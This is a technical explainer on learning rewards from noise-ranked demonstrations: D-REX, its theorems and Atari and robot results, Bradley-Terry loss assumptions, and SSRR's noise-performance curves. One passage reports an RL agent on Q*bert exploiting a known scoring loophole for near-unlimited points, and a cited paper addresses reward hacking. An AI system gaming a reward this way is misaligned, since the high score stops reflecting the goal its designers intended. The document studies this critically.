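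The number of errors is also an imperfect measure of return. In the room, a wrong step and the step back reduce the return by 2 points on open floor, but by 6 if the wrong step is onto the rug. A run with two mistakes on open floor thus has a higher return than a run with one wrong step onto the rug. Several actions are also often equally good in an open room, so assuming a single optimal action counts some harmless moves as errors.

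Brown and colleagues address the dependence between states with a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the noisy clone's total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²(1 − c(1 − ε)). This bound rises with the noise level, but the actual cost need not. The bound is also too loose to be informative here, because no policy can have a total cost above T. In a 1,000-step run, the bound is greater than T if the clone errs more than once in 1,000 steps.

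In the main text, Brown and colleagues say they prove that return falls with high probability at each higher noise level. The appendix supports the weaker claim that the number of errors rises with noise if the clone does better than chance and the simplifications hold.

### Measured degradation

The experiments provide better support for the ranking rule. Brown and colleagues cloned partly trained PPO agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, then plotted the clones' average true return at increasing noise levels. Each point averaged five runs for the two simulated robots and 20 for Atari. The clones generally started near the demonstrator's average and declined to the level of random play. The HalfCheetah clone was an exception, starting at an average of −116, well below the demonstration's 188. Brown and colleagues describe the decline as "near-monotonic", so average return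 didn't always fall as noise increased.

Brown and colleagues deliberately picked agents that were much better than random play and much worse than fully trained ones. These demonstrators suited the method because noise could make them perform worse and a new policy could outperform them. The plots don't cover people with consistent bad habits. Drawing them also requires the true reward, so someone who uses D-REX because the reward is unknown can't draw the same plot to check whether the assumption holds.

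### How much a correct ranking reveals

Even a perfectly correct ranking may not identify the reward. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, and write Φ(i) for the feature totals of run i. If run i is better than run j, then

w · (Φ(i) − Φ(j)) > 0.

This inequality rules out every weight vector w on one side of a plane through the origin. Brown and colleagues limit the size of w so that the remaining weights have a finite volume, which they call the reward ambiguity.

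The paper uses an example to explain why rankings help. An agent can choose among three actions with very different rewards, and the learner sees only that an expert chooses the best one. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two fully explains the expert's choice. But if the best action stops working, this reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the second-best action to the worst, whereas a complete ranking would. More generally, a ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity about the reward than knowing only the optimal policy, because the ranking includes every comparison with the optimal policy and adds others.

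Brown and colleagues then estimate how quickly comparisons narrow the possibilities. If each random comparison eliminates half of the remaining volume, k comparisons leave a share of 1/2^k. Reducing the ambiguity by x% therefore takes

k = log₂[1 / (1 − x/100)]

comparisons. For 99%, this is log₂(100) = 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough.

Even for truly random comparisons, this result needs qualification because its derivation treats all wrong rewards as equally easy to eliminate. A reward very close to the true one agrees with it on almost every pair and usually survives. With only two features, k comparisons in random directions leave, on average, exactly 1/(k + 1) of the possible directions of w. Seven comparisons therefore leave 12.5%, and getting down to 1% takes 99.

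With many features, each of the first few comparisons removes about half of the remaining directions, but the fraction left is then a poor guide to accuracy. With 100 features, seven random comparisons leave slightly less than 1% of the possible directions, yet a typical remaining direction is still about 87 degrees from the true reward, and 90 degrees would mean no relationship.

Brown and colleagues note that random comparisons of this kind aren't feasible in practice, and they use noise instead to obtain a wide variety of ranked runs. But these runs all come from the same clone, and every comparison is between that clone and a more random version of it, so many pairs can repeat the same information.

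Suppose three runs across the room all reach the dock. The run without noise takes 12 steps and touches no rug tiles. A noisier run takes 14 steps, one of them on the rug, and the noisiest takes 16 steps, two of them on the rug. Let p be the penalty for a step and q the extra penalty for a rug tile. All three comparisons between runs reduce to the same condition, 2p + q > 0, so thousands more runs with the same pattern would give no further information about p and q.

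The true reward, with p = 1 and q = 4, satisfies the condition. So does p = −1 and q = 3, which rewards the robot for every step and encourages it to wander off the rug forever. The judge's earlier comparisons could separate the two penalties because the wide detour and the fourteen-step wander differ only in length, whereas noise tends to change length and rug contact together. Real runs vary more than these three, so they would rule out more reward functions, but they are not guaranteed to vary in the ways needed to separate the penalties.

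A habit can create a more serious problem. Suppose again that the person always swings wide of the rug. A clone without noise does the same, but its noisy runs drift into the gap between the detour and the rug, where the best route passes. Since the tiles there are more common in noisy runs, the reward network may learn to penalise them. A fault that all the demonstrations share doesn't affect the ranking in T-REX, but in D-REX the noise disrupts the fault, so the ranking can make it look like part of the goal.

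### From a better reward to a better policy

Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for extrapolation. Let δ be the largest error in the learned reward at any state and γ the discount factor. Let m be the largest difference between the optimal policy and the learned policy in the discounted total of any feature. If the absolute values of the learned weights add up to at most 1, the learned policy is guaranteed to beat the demonstrations' average return whenever

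optimal return − demonstrations' average return > m + 2δ/(1 − γ).

The last term comes from reward errors of at most δ per step, which add up to at most δ/(1 − γ) over a discounted run. In the worst case, the learned reward underestimates the optimal policy's return by this amount and overestimates the learned policy's return by the same amount, hence the factor of 2. The term m accounts for the difference in the features that the two policies collect.

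With a discount of 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the last term is 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 under the learned reward. On that scale, the demonstrations must fall short of the optimum by 2 points plus m. A reward error of 0.1 raises the 2 points to 20.

The term m can be large even for an excellent policy, because two good policies can behave very differently. But m isn't needed if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. That policy earns at least as much of the learned reward as the truly optimal policy does, so the difference in their features doesn't increase the required gap, which is then 2δ/(1 − γ).

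The guarantee is easier to obtain when the demonstrations are worse, because they leave more room for improvement. But ranking by added noise requires a cloned policy that is clearly better than random. The method therefore suits a mediocre demonstrator better than a very good or very bad one.

It is much harder to know whether δ is small. Measuring it requires the true reward, and the theorem uses the largest error over all states, including states that no noisy run reached. The theorem applies to a reward from any source, so it gives no reason to expect rankings made by adding noise to produce an accurate reward.

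### Results on robots and Atari games

Brown and colleagues trained three policies on each learned reward and reported the one with the best average true return over 20 test runs. The table compares that policy with the best single demonstration, the clone, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). For Atari, the final column shows results for a PPO agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

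| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Clone | GAIL | Survival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
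| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. HalfCheetah is perhaps the most impressive case, because the final policy achieved five times the demonstration's return even though the clone used to generate the ranking performed poorly.

As with T-REX, choosing the best of three runs inflates the scores. The average improvement of 39% that Brown and colleagues report for Atari, excluding Q*bert, is also hard to interpret because it includes a gain of 226% on Beam Rider and a "loss" of 168% on Pong, where scores can be negative and percentages mean very little.

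On Hopper, D-REX was less successful than the comparison with the demonstration suggests. GAIL scored higher and varied less, with a standard deviation of 692 against 1,574 for D-REX. A policy could therefore surpass the best demonstration on this task without any ranking, possibly because Hopper's standard reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode ends when it falls. An imitator would earn more than the demonstrator just by falling less often.

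The method clearly failed on Pong. The clone averaged 8.6, but the reward learned from its noisy runs produced a policy that averaged −9.5 and lost at least one game 21–0. An agent that only tried to survive did slightly better than that policy. T-REX also produced a weak Pong policy using the true ranking, so the noise may not be the only problem.

On the other six games, D-REX's worst run scored higher than the demonstrator's. In Beam Rider, for example, its lowest score was 2,916, compared with 900 for the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues present this as evidence of safer behaviour, but they took the worst run from the best of the three trained policies, so a user who trained only one policy could do worse.

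### Learning the goal or learning to survive

In most of these games, better players survive longer, and noise tends to end a game early. A reward for staying alive could therefore explain much of the ranking by noise. Squashing the learned Atari rewards into the range from 0 to 1, as in T-REX, also favours longer games. Brown and colleagues tested the survival bonus to check whether it alone could explain the results.

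D-REX scored higher than the bonus alone on every game except Pong, so it seems to have learned something more. But the bonus alone was enough to beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, so those three of D-REX's six Atari successes are weak evidence that it recovered the goal.

The contrast between D-REX and the survival bonus is sharpest in Enduro and Seaquest, where the bonus fails because a player can keep the game going indefinitely by doing nothing. However, D-REX also received hand-ranked runs of a player doing nothing, and these discourage that behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the noise. A better test would have removed those runs from D-REX or added a penalty for inactivity to the survival bonus.

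Some of the reward networks' predictions are hard to explain with a constant bonus. Among held-out Seaquest frames, the lowest predicted reward came one frame before a shark destroyed the submarine, although predicting a collision is still closely related to survival. In Breakout, the highest came when many of the bricks were gone. Brown and colleagues also compared predicted and true returns on unseen games by better-trained agents and found a fairly strong correlation on most tasks.

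On Q*bert, the high score comes from what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) had described two ways to exploit the game. In one, the player lures enemies off the board, as the T-REX policy did, and earns enough points to replace the life lost in each jump. In the other, the player finishes the first level and then hops between platforms, seemingly at random. The game never advances to the next level, the platforms blink, and the score climbs towards a million. Brown and colleagues don't specify which loophole their agent used. Either one can keep a game going for a long time, so it isn't surprising that the plain survival bonus also reached 17,074.

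Brown and colleagues didn't report a survival test for the robots. Such a test would have been especially useful for Hopper, where staying upright counts directly towards the return.

### Other tasks and a second team

The nine D-REX tasks leave out Ant and Hero, on which T-REX had failed badly even with a true ranking. On the seven Atari games in both papers, D-REX scored higher than T-REX on Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders and lower on the other four. The demonstrations differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a true ranking with one based on added noise. On Breakout, Enduro and Pong, though, D-REX did worse despite starting from better demonstrations.

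Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, tested D-REX on three robots as a baseline for their own method. D-REX's policies again beat the best demonstration, scoring 1,619 against 1,085 on HalfCheetah, 1,574 against 1,253 on Hopper, and 2,185 against 1,202 on Ant. These results independently support the claim that rankings made by adding noise can lead to policies that outperform the demonstrator.

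Their results also suggest that the learned rewards are unreliable. Chen and colleagues generated five datasets for each robot from cloned policies and measured how well the D-REX rewards correlated with the true one. The average correlation was 0.85 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Ant, but −0.02 on Hopper, so on average the Hopper reward did not track true performance. For the policy scores, they trained on whichever of the five rewards had the highest correlation. A user without the true reward couldn't select a reward this way, and on Hopper an unlucky choice could lead to a poor policy.

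The results also depended on which policy produced the runs. When Chen and colleagues replaced the clone with a policy from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward and a policy together, the average correlation rose to 0.80 on Hopper but fell from 0.62 to 0.34 on Ant. The labelling rule and the loss were unchanged, so how informative a noise-made ranking is can depend on the policy used to imitate the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues also criticise the loss for using the order of the noise levels but ignoring the distances between them.

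## What the Bradley-Terry loss assumes when noise supplies the labels

D-REX ranks a cloned policy's runs by how much noise the learner added. It keeps the Bradley-Terry loss of T-REX and changes only the source of the labels. The Bradley-Terry formula describes how a judge makes mistakes, but no judge labels the runs in D-REX. Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that this mismatch leads to wrongly spaced returns. Their theorem is correct, but it holds under narrower conditions than they state, and the labels cause more of the problem than the formula does.

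### How the two kinds of label go wrong

Suppose two runs have returns of 95 and 75. A Bradley-Terry judge with β = 0.1 prefers the worse run 12% of the time, whatever produced the runs. With returns of 95 and 35, the judge is wrong only 0.25% of the time. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) makes a similar but less specific assumption, that the probability of a correct label can be any increasing function of the gap between the two true scores, from 0.5 upwards.

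When noise supplies the labels, each label depends only on the two noise levels, not on the returns. If the learner runs the clone at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 0.2, it labels the first run as better even when the second earned twice the return. Repeating the comparison gives the same label every time.

How often such labels are wrong depends on how much the returns at different noise levels overlap. Suppose that returns at each level are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. If the averages at two levels are 100 and 90, the difference in return between one run from each level has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28.3. The label is wrong when the noisier run has the higher return, which happens with probability Φ(−10/28.3), or about 36%. With averages of 100 and 30, the probability is Φ(−70/28.3), or about 0.7%.

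Surprisingly, this example leads back to the logistic curve. Take one run from each level, with returns x and y, and ask how likely it is that x came from the less noisy level. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the two averages and σ for the standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the squared terms in the normal densities cancel, which leaves

P(x came from the less noisy level) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)(x − y)/σ²)].

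This is the Bradley-Terry formula with inverse temperature β = (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ², which is 10/400 = 0.025 for the first pair of levels and 70/400 = 0.175 for the second. The table shows how often each kind of label is wrong for a given gap in returns.

| Gap between the two returns | Judge with β = 0.1 | Noise-made label, averages 100 and 90 | Noise-made label, averages 100 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.8% | 46.9% | 29.4% |
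| 20 | 11.9% | 37.8% | 2.9% |
| 60 | 0.25% | 18.2% | 0.003% |

So labels made by noise also tend to be wrong on close pairs. But the judge has the same β for every comparison, while β differs between pairs of noise levels. D-REX fits all the pairs of levels with a single β, so a scale of returns that suits the first pair is seven times too small for the second.

The logistic form also depends on the two noise levels having the same spread in returns. Suppose the less noisy runs average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, while the noisier runs all fail in much the same way and average 30 with a standard deviation of 5. A return of 0 is so unusual for the noisier policy that it more probably came from the less noisy one. A score fitted to these labels would be lowest at returns of about 25 and would rise as returns fell below that.

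*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found that more data still helped when the rate of Bradley-Terry errors was close to the 36% in the first example. The predicted growth fitted only slightly less well than with noiseless labels (R² of 0.951 against 0.992 for the smallest reward model). But a Bradley-Terry judge's errors can average out. The paper's proof for noisy labels ranks each response by the fraction of its comparisons it wins. The expected fraction rises with the response's score, so enough comparisons put the responses in nearly the right order.

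In D-REX, a run's share of wins depends only on its noise level. With 20 levels and five runs at each, every run at ε = 0 wins all 95 of its comparisons with runs at other levels, and every run at ε = 0.95 loses all 95, however well it went. More comparisons among the same runs can't correct this, so the learner has to generate new runs, and even those show only how the levels differ on average.

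Simulations of human feedback often imitate the errors a human judge would make, so they are weak evidence about labels supplied by noise. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. They added noise to the underlying rewards instead of flipping labels at random, so that mistakes would fall mainly on segments with similar rewards.

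Metz and colleagues' treatment of demonstrations is closer to D-REX. They paired expert demonstrations with runs of random policies and labelled the demonstrations as better, which amounts to ranking by noise with only two noise levels, 0 and 1. They found that this worked better than pairing the demonstrations with other suboptimal runs. That fits the calculation above, where widely separated averages give few wrong labels. However, their demonstrations came from the best expert policies available, not from a mediocre clone.

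### What a perfect fit would learn

The normal example assumes that runs differ only in their return, but a reward network receives much more information. With unlimited data from one pair of noise levels and no restrictions on the network, the loss is minimized when a trajectory's predicted return equals a constant plus the log of the ratio of its probability under the less noisy policy to its probability under the noisier one.

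The environment's randomness cancels in this ratio, so only the actions matter. Suppose there are four actions, the clone always picks the same one in a given state, and the noise levels are 0.05 and 0.2. The clone's chosen action occurs with probability 0.9625 at the lower noise level and 0.85 at the higher one. Each of the other three actions occurs with probability 0.0125 and 0.05, respectively. The best-fitting reward is therefore log(0.9625/0.85) = +0.12 for every step that agrees with the clone and log(0.0125/0.05) = −1.39 for every step that doesn't.

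A policy trained on this reward would copy the clone. In the room with the rug, it would keep taking the wide detour, because the learned reward doesn't depend on the true reward. If a Bradley-Terry judge supplied the labels instead, a perfect fit would recover the differences in true return up to scale.

Ranking by noise can therefore produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrator only if something prevents the network from fitting the labels this way. In D-REX, the network receives observations but not actions, and it trains on a limited number of runs. Both restrictions favour simpler explanations of the labels, such as a penalty for touching the rug. D-REX's improvements over its demonstrators suggest that these restrictions are often enough, though a larger network or more runs could weaken their effect.

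### The midpoint theorem

The objection from Chen and colleagues concerns the distances between returns. Take three trajectories with increasing noise levels and call their predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. The loss contains one term for each pair. Now hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The term for trajectories 1 and 3 is then constant, and the part that depends on r₂ is

log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + log(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂)).

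The slope of the first term with respect to r₂ is the model's probability that trajectory 2 beats trajectory 1. The slope of the second is minus the probability that trajectory 3 beats trajectory 2. The two cancel when both labels are equally likely to be wrong, which requires equal gaps:

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

This result does not depend on the noise levels. Chen and colleagues point out that levels of 0, 1 and 100% therefore give the same middle return as levels of 0, 50 and 100%. But a policy with 1% noise usually performs almost as well as one with none, so its return should be close to r₁.

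In the example of the three routes across the room, the true returns are 10, 8 and 2. If the learned returns of the best and worst routes are fixed at 10 and 2 and the labels are all in the right order, the loss is lowest when the wide detour's learned return is 6 instead of its true value of 8.

Chen and colleagues blame the Luce choice rule for this. But the same loss gives the right answer with labels from a Bradley-Terry judge. Let a be the share of labels that favour trajectory 1 over trajectory 2, and b the share that favour 2 over 3. Write p₁₂ and p₂₃ for the probabilities that the model assigns to those two outcomes. The condition for the minimum becomes

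p₁₂ − a = p₂₃ − b.

For the three routes, a judge with β = 1 would give a = 88.1% and b = 99.8%, and a middle return of 8 satisfies the condition exactly. The loss estimates the distance between two returns from how often the labels for that pair differ. Labels generated from noise always rank a pair the same way, so a and b are both 1, which puts the middle return at the midpoint. The problem comes from applying a model of fallible judgement to labels that are unanimous by construction.

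Chen and colleagues also cite Bobu and colleagues' objection that Luce's rule suits discrete, distinct options better than robot trajectories, which are continuous and often similar. This is a serious problem when modeling a demonstrator who chooses among all possible trajectories, but it matters less here because D-REX compares only two trajectories at a time.

### Where the theorem stops applying

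By the theorem, optimising the loss places r₂ at the midpoint, but the proof fixes r₁ and r₃. If all three returns are free, no finite returns minimise the loss. Doubling every gap always lowers it, and it approaches zero only as the gaps grow without limit. Gradient descent from three equal returns still keeps r₂ exactly halfway between the other two as they move apart. In practice, something else has to stop the growth, such as ending training early or limiting the size of the rewards.

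The three-trajectory case isn't quite as general as Chen and colleagues present it. With four trajectories and the outer two returns fixed 3 apart, the best gaps are uneven, at about 0.82, 1.36 and 0.82. But these gaps don't depend on the noise levels either, which is the more important part of their point.

D-REX also doesn't always compare every pair. In the robot experiments, it compares only runs whose noise levels differ by at least 0.3, so it never compares runs at 0% and 1% noise. Without that pair, no term in the three-trajectory loss favors r₂ < r₁.

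The theorem's most important limit is its assumption that the learner can set each return independently. In D-REX, trajectories that visit the same states have related returns. In the room, a twelve-step run at 1% noise has an 89% chance of containing no random action. It is then identical to the run without noise, so any reward function must give both the same return. The loss for that pair stays at 0.69, and the midpoint is impossible.

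Less extreme cases work similarly. Suppose three runs differ only in that they cross zero, one and ten rug tiles. With a fixed penalty per tile, the middle return lies a tenth of the way from the best to the worst, whatever the size of the penalty. The reward function therefore gives the returns the right relative spacing, even though the learner received only a ranking of the runs.

The theorem therefore matters more the closer the network comes to memorising the runs. The network would behave roughly as Chen and colleagues describe if it could recognise each of a hundred training runs and assign it any return, but not if it had to fit all the runs with a few shared features. Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), replaces the ranking with estimates of how performance falls as noise increases.

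### When the order is enough

Placing the middle return at the midpoint would do no harm if only the order of the returns mattered. Sun and colleagues argue that order is enough when a reward model is used, as is common with language models, to pick the highest-scoring of many generated answers. Any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same answer, so in their view the Bradley-Terry model isn't necessary.

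Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that receives one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Its log-odds serve as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. Bradley-Terry did better only when the error rate was below 10%, and the classifiers' performance fell less as errors rose towards 38%. These errors followed a logistic curve, so the experiment didn't test the error pattern of rankings based on noise levels. In D-REX, such a classifier would only learn to predict how noisy a run was.

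The argument about order also doesn't fully apply to robots. An increasing transformation of the return leaves the ranking of finished trajectories unchanged, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, and transforming those rewards can change the ranking. If the learned reward subtracts 1.1 points for a step on the rug instead of 5, it still ranks open floor above rug. But the straight path across the rug now has a return of 20 − 3 − 3.3 = 13.7, which is higher than the close detour's 10.

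The distances between returns also matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the close detour succeeds half the time, for a return of 10, and otherwise ends on the rug, for a return of 2. Its average return is 6, so the wide detour, which always returns 8, is better. If the learned reward gave the wide detour a return of 6 instead, the two options would look equally good. Since reinforcement learning maximises average return, a reward with the right order but the wrong distances can lead to the wrong policy.

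### Learning from labels without errors

Another option is to drop the model of errors and treat every label as correct. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this with linear programming. The reward is a weighted sum of features proposed by a language model. For each label, the preferred trajectory must score higher than the other by at least a small margin, and the absolute values of the weights must sum to at most a fixed limit.

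The limit prevents the unbounded growth that occurs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The method also doesn't tend towards the midpoint, because every set of weights that meets the constraints is an equally good solution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues narrow these down by looking for pairs of trajectories that some of the remaining rewards rank one way and some the other. This avoids the repeated information that comparing runs of the same clone can produce.

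A single wrong label can leave the program with no solution. The two identical runs at 0 and 1% noise are enough to cause this, since neither can score higher than the other. With 36% of labels wrong, contradictions would be almost certain. Labels made from noise are consistent as an order over noise levels, but there may still be no reward over states that satisfies them all.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest assuming that labels are noiseless when they come from a language model, which may be more consistent than a person. Their experiments don't settle whether this assumption is better than Bradley-Terry, because one condition used 1,000 noiseless labels and the other used 2,000 Bradley-Terry labels.

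### Adding information about strength

If disagreement between labels shows how far apart two options are in reward, comparisons between options with similar rewards should be the most useful for measuring that difference. A theoretical result by Sun and colleagues supports this. Their bound on the error in an estimated reward difference grows in proportion to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is roughly the probability of preferring the better option. That factor is about 10 for a reward gap of 2 and about 3,000 for a gap of 8, because a judge who almost always picks the better option provides little information about the size of the gap.

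In one of their experiments, though, they scored ten answers to each prompt and compared only the two middle-ranked ones, which were very similar. The resulting reward models often failed to improve the language model's answers. Comparing the best and worst of the ten worked much better. D-REX faces the same trade-off when it discards pairs with similar noise levels, since those pairs could have shown how little a small amount of noise matters.

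In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to measure preference strength directly. They note that strength is hard to infer from choices when annotators see each comparison only once, as in most large datasets. They instead rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest using a separate signal, such as how quickly a person answered or how many annotators agreed. Their method adds an artificial comparison with zero strength at the bottom of the ranking, then fits the reward differences to this ranking with the Plackett-Luce model. With only one real comparison, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

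The room example shows how this removes the midpoint. The three comparisons between routes have strengths of 8, 6 and 2, and under the true returns the model gives the correct ranking of these strengths a probability of 76%. Moving the wide detour's return from 8 to the midpoint, 6, changes the strengths to 8, 4 and 4 and lowers that probability to 47%. However, the same move improves the Bradley-Terry loss on the three correct labels, from 0.13 to 0.04.

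The benefits depend on which signal is used. In synthetic tests with simulated response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. They then used MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Using agreement among four annotators raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, but response times worked poorly. The annotators' own ratings of each preference as clear or slight added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

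The experiments on control tasks are closer to D-REX. They used the true difference in return as the strength signal for three simulated robots and a driving task, with 5,000 comparisons per task. The learned rewards were generally more accurate and the policies tended to improve, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. A learner that ranks by noise doesn't have access to the true differences in return, so its gains will probably be smaller.

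Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test the gap between two noise levels as a substitute for preference strength. It would work in their method only if a larger gap in noise meant a larger gap in return. The two gaps wouldn't have to be proportional, because the method needs only the order of the strengths. But if a policy already fails completely at ε = 0.5, going from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing, while going from 0 to 0.3 could ruin its performance. Ranking those comparisons by noise gap would put them in the wrong order.

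### Comparing decisions instead of returns

Bradley-Terry reward learning also assumes that people compare the sum of rewards in each trajectory. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed instead that people compare regret, which is how much the choices in a segment reduce the return that was achievable at its start. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report that Knox and colleagues found regret to predict human preferences between segments better than the sum of rewards does.

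When nothing happens by chance, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − [sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)],

where V is the highest return achievable from a state onwards. Suppose that one segment shows the robot one step from the dock. It moves away, comes back and then docks, which earns 20 − 3 = 17. The best it could have done was 19, so its regret is 2. Another segment shows the first three steps of the close detour. The sum of rewards is −3, but these steps are part of the best route, so the regret is 0. The Bradley-Terry model with summed rewards strongly favours the robot that dithered at the dock, while a person judging the quality of the driving might well prefer the other.

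The two models make the same predictions for complete crossings. Every crossing starts at the door and ends at the dock, so its regret is 10 minus its return, and a difference in regret is a difference in return with the sign reversed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use full trajectories with shared start and end points for this reason when they simulate human labels. They accept that this makes it harder to tell which steps deserve the credit.

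This distinction matters for D-REX because its networks learn from fragments. A random action adds regret at the step where it occurs if the clone would have chosen a better one, but a fragment's sum of rewards may depend mostly on which part of the task it shows. A label based on noise is therefore better evidence about two fragments' regret than about their sums of rewards, at least when the clone acts well. The loss still uses the label to fit the sums. Replacing the sum with regret would require V for each candidate reward, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider regret too computationally demanding to calculate in their continuous environments, even when the true reward is known.

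## Measuring how performance falls as noise rises, 2020 to 2021

The labels in D-REX show which of two runs had less noise, but not how much better that run is likely to be. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the difference by measuring how performance falls as noise rises. Their method, SSRR, uses a curve of return against noise to give every run a target return, then trains the reward network to reproduce those targets. It therefore needs neither pairs of runs nor a model of a fallible judge. But the true return is unknown at every noise level, so SSRR has to estimate the curve from the same poor demonstrations.

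### A curve with four parameters

To find the general shape of the curve, Chen and colleagues took trained policies for five Atari games and five robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They replaced a growing share of each policy's actions with random ones and recorded the true return. They describe the results with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with flat ends and a steep middle:

σ(ε) = c / [1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))] + y₀.

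The curve falls when c is positive and k is negative. In that case, y₀ is the floor that the return approaches at high noise, and c is the height of the upper plateau above that floor. The parameter x₀ is the noise level at which the return is halfway between the plateau and the floor, and the magnitude of k determines how steeply the return falls around that point.

With a floor of 0, a height of 100, k = −10 and x₀ = 0.4, the sigmoid gives a return of 98.2 without noise, 98.0 at 1% noise, 26.9 at 50% and 0.2 at 100%. For three runs at 0, 1 and 100% noise, the midpoint theorem would put the middle return at about 49, which the sigmoid corrects to 98.0.

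The average R², the share of the variation in return that a curve accounts for, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 for the shape that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. D-REX never fits a curve, so the second figure tests their interpretation of its loss. The Atari fits are weaker evidence than they look because they fit four free parameters to only five noise levels. Even a linear model with four parameters would reach an average R² of 0.75 on five points of pure noise.

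The choice of policies matters more, because Chen and colleagues had trained theirs to be optimal, whereas SSRR starts from suboptimal demonstrations. Unlike an optimal policy, a bad one can improve with noise. For example, if a simulated cheetah has learned to slide backwards, random actions bring it closer to a standstill and raise its return. A sigmoid either rises or falls along its whole length, so it can't describe a policy that improves with a little noise and then gets worse with more. The D-REX plots for clones of partly trained agents are closer to SSRR's case, but they don't show that the decline follows a sigmoid.

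### From the demonstrations to a new reward

SSRR starts by learning an initial reward and an initial policy with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. AIRL trains two networks against each other. One is a policy π. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations:

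D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)].

Here f is the learned reward. In each round, the policy π generates some runs, the discriminator D learns to distinguish them from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning updates the policy to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π. The policy therefore gets a higher reward for actions that look like the demonstrator's. Unlike a cloned policy, it trains in the environment, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

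SSRR then injects noise into the AIRL policy at 21 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. It adds up the initial reward along each run and fits the sigmoid to these estimated returns by least squares. The fit smooths out erratic outputs from the reward network.

Finally, SSRR discards the initial reward and trains a new network R̂ to minimise the average over all runs of

[Σ R̂(s, a) − σ(ε)]²,

where ε is the noise level of the run. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the final policy on R̂.

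Identical runs at 0 and 1% noise are less of a problem for regression than for ranking. In the example above, their targets are 98.2 and 98.0, so the network can predict 98.1 for both with almost no error.

However, as in D-REX, the noise level alone determines a run's label, and no run's target is higher than the curve's value at zero noise. The final policy can outperform the initial one only if the network predicts higher returns than this for behaviour outside its training data.

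### Noisy-AIRL

The initial reward has to score runs that are almost entirely random, but standard AIRL trains it only on the demonstrations and the current policy's runs. As the policy improves, neither source may contain many of the states that a very noisy run reaches. The network's reward estimates for those states can be arbitrary, and the curve of performance against noise depends on them.

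Chen and colleagues' solution, Noisy-AIRL, injects noise into the policy during adversarial training. The discriminator then trains on a wider range of states and learns to separate noisy behaviour from the demonstrations. The added noise changes both the policy that generates the runs and the reward that scores them.

### Better data or a better loss?

Chen and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true returns for different combinations of loss and data, averaging over five trials. These are the most informative rows for Hopper and Ant:

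| Robot and source of the runs | SSRR loss | D-REX loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, cloned policy | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Hopper, Noisy-AIRL | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Ant, AIRL | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Ant, Noisy-AIRL | 0.97 | 0.20 |

On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement comes from the data. Both losses fail on runs from a cloned policy and work well on runs from Noisy-AIRL, where the SSRR loss adds only 0.06. The cloned policy may fall over so early at every noise level that its runs contain little information about what separates good from bad behaviour.

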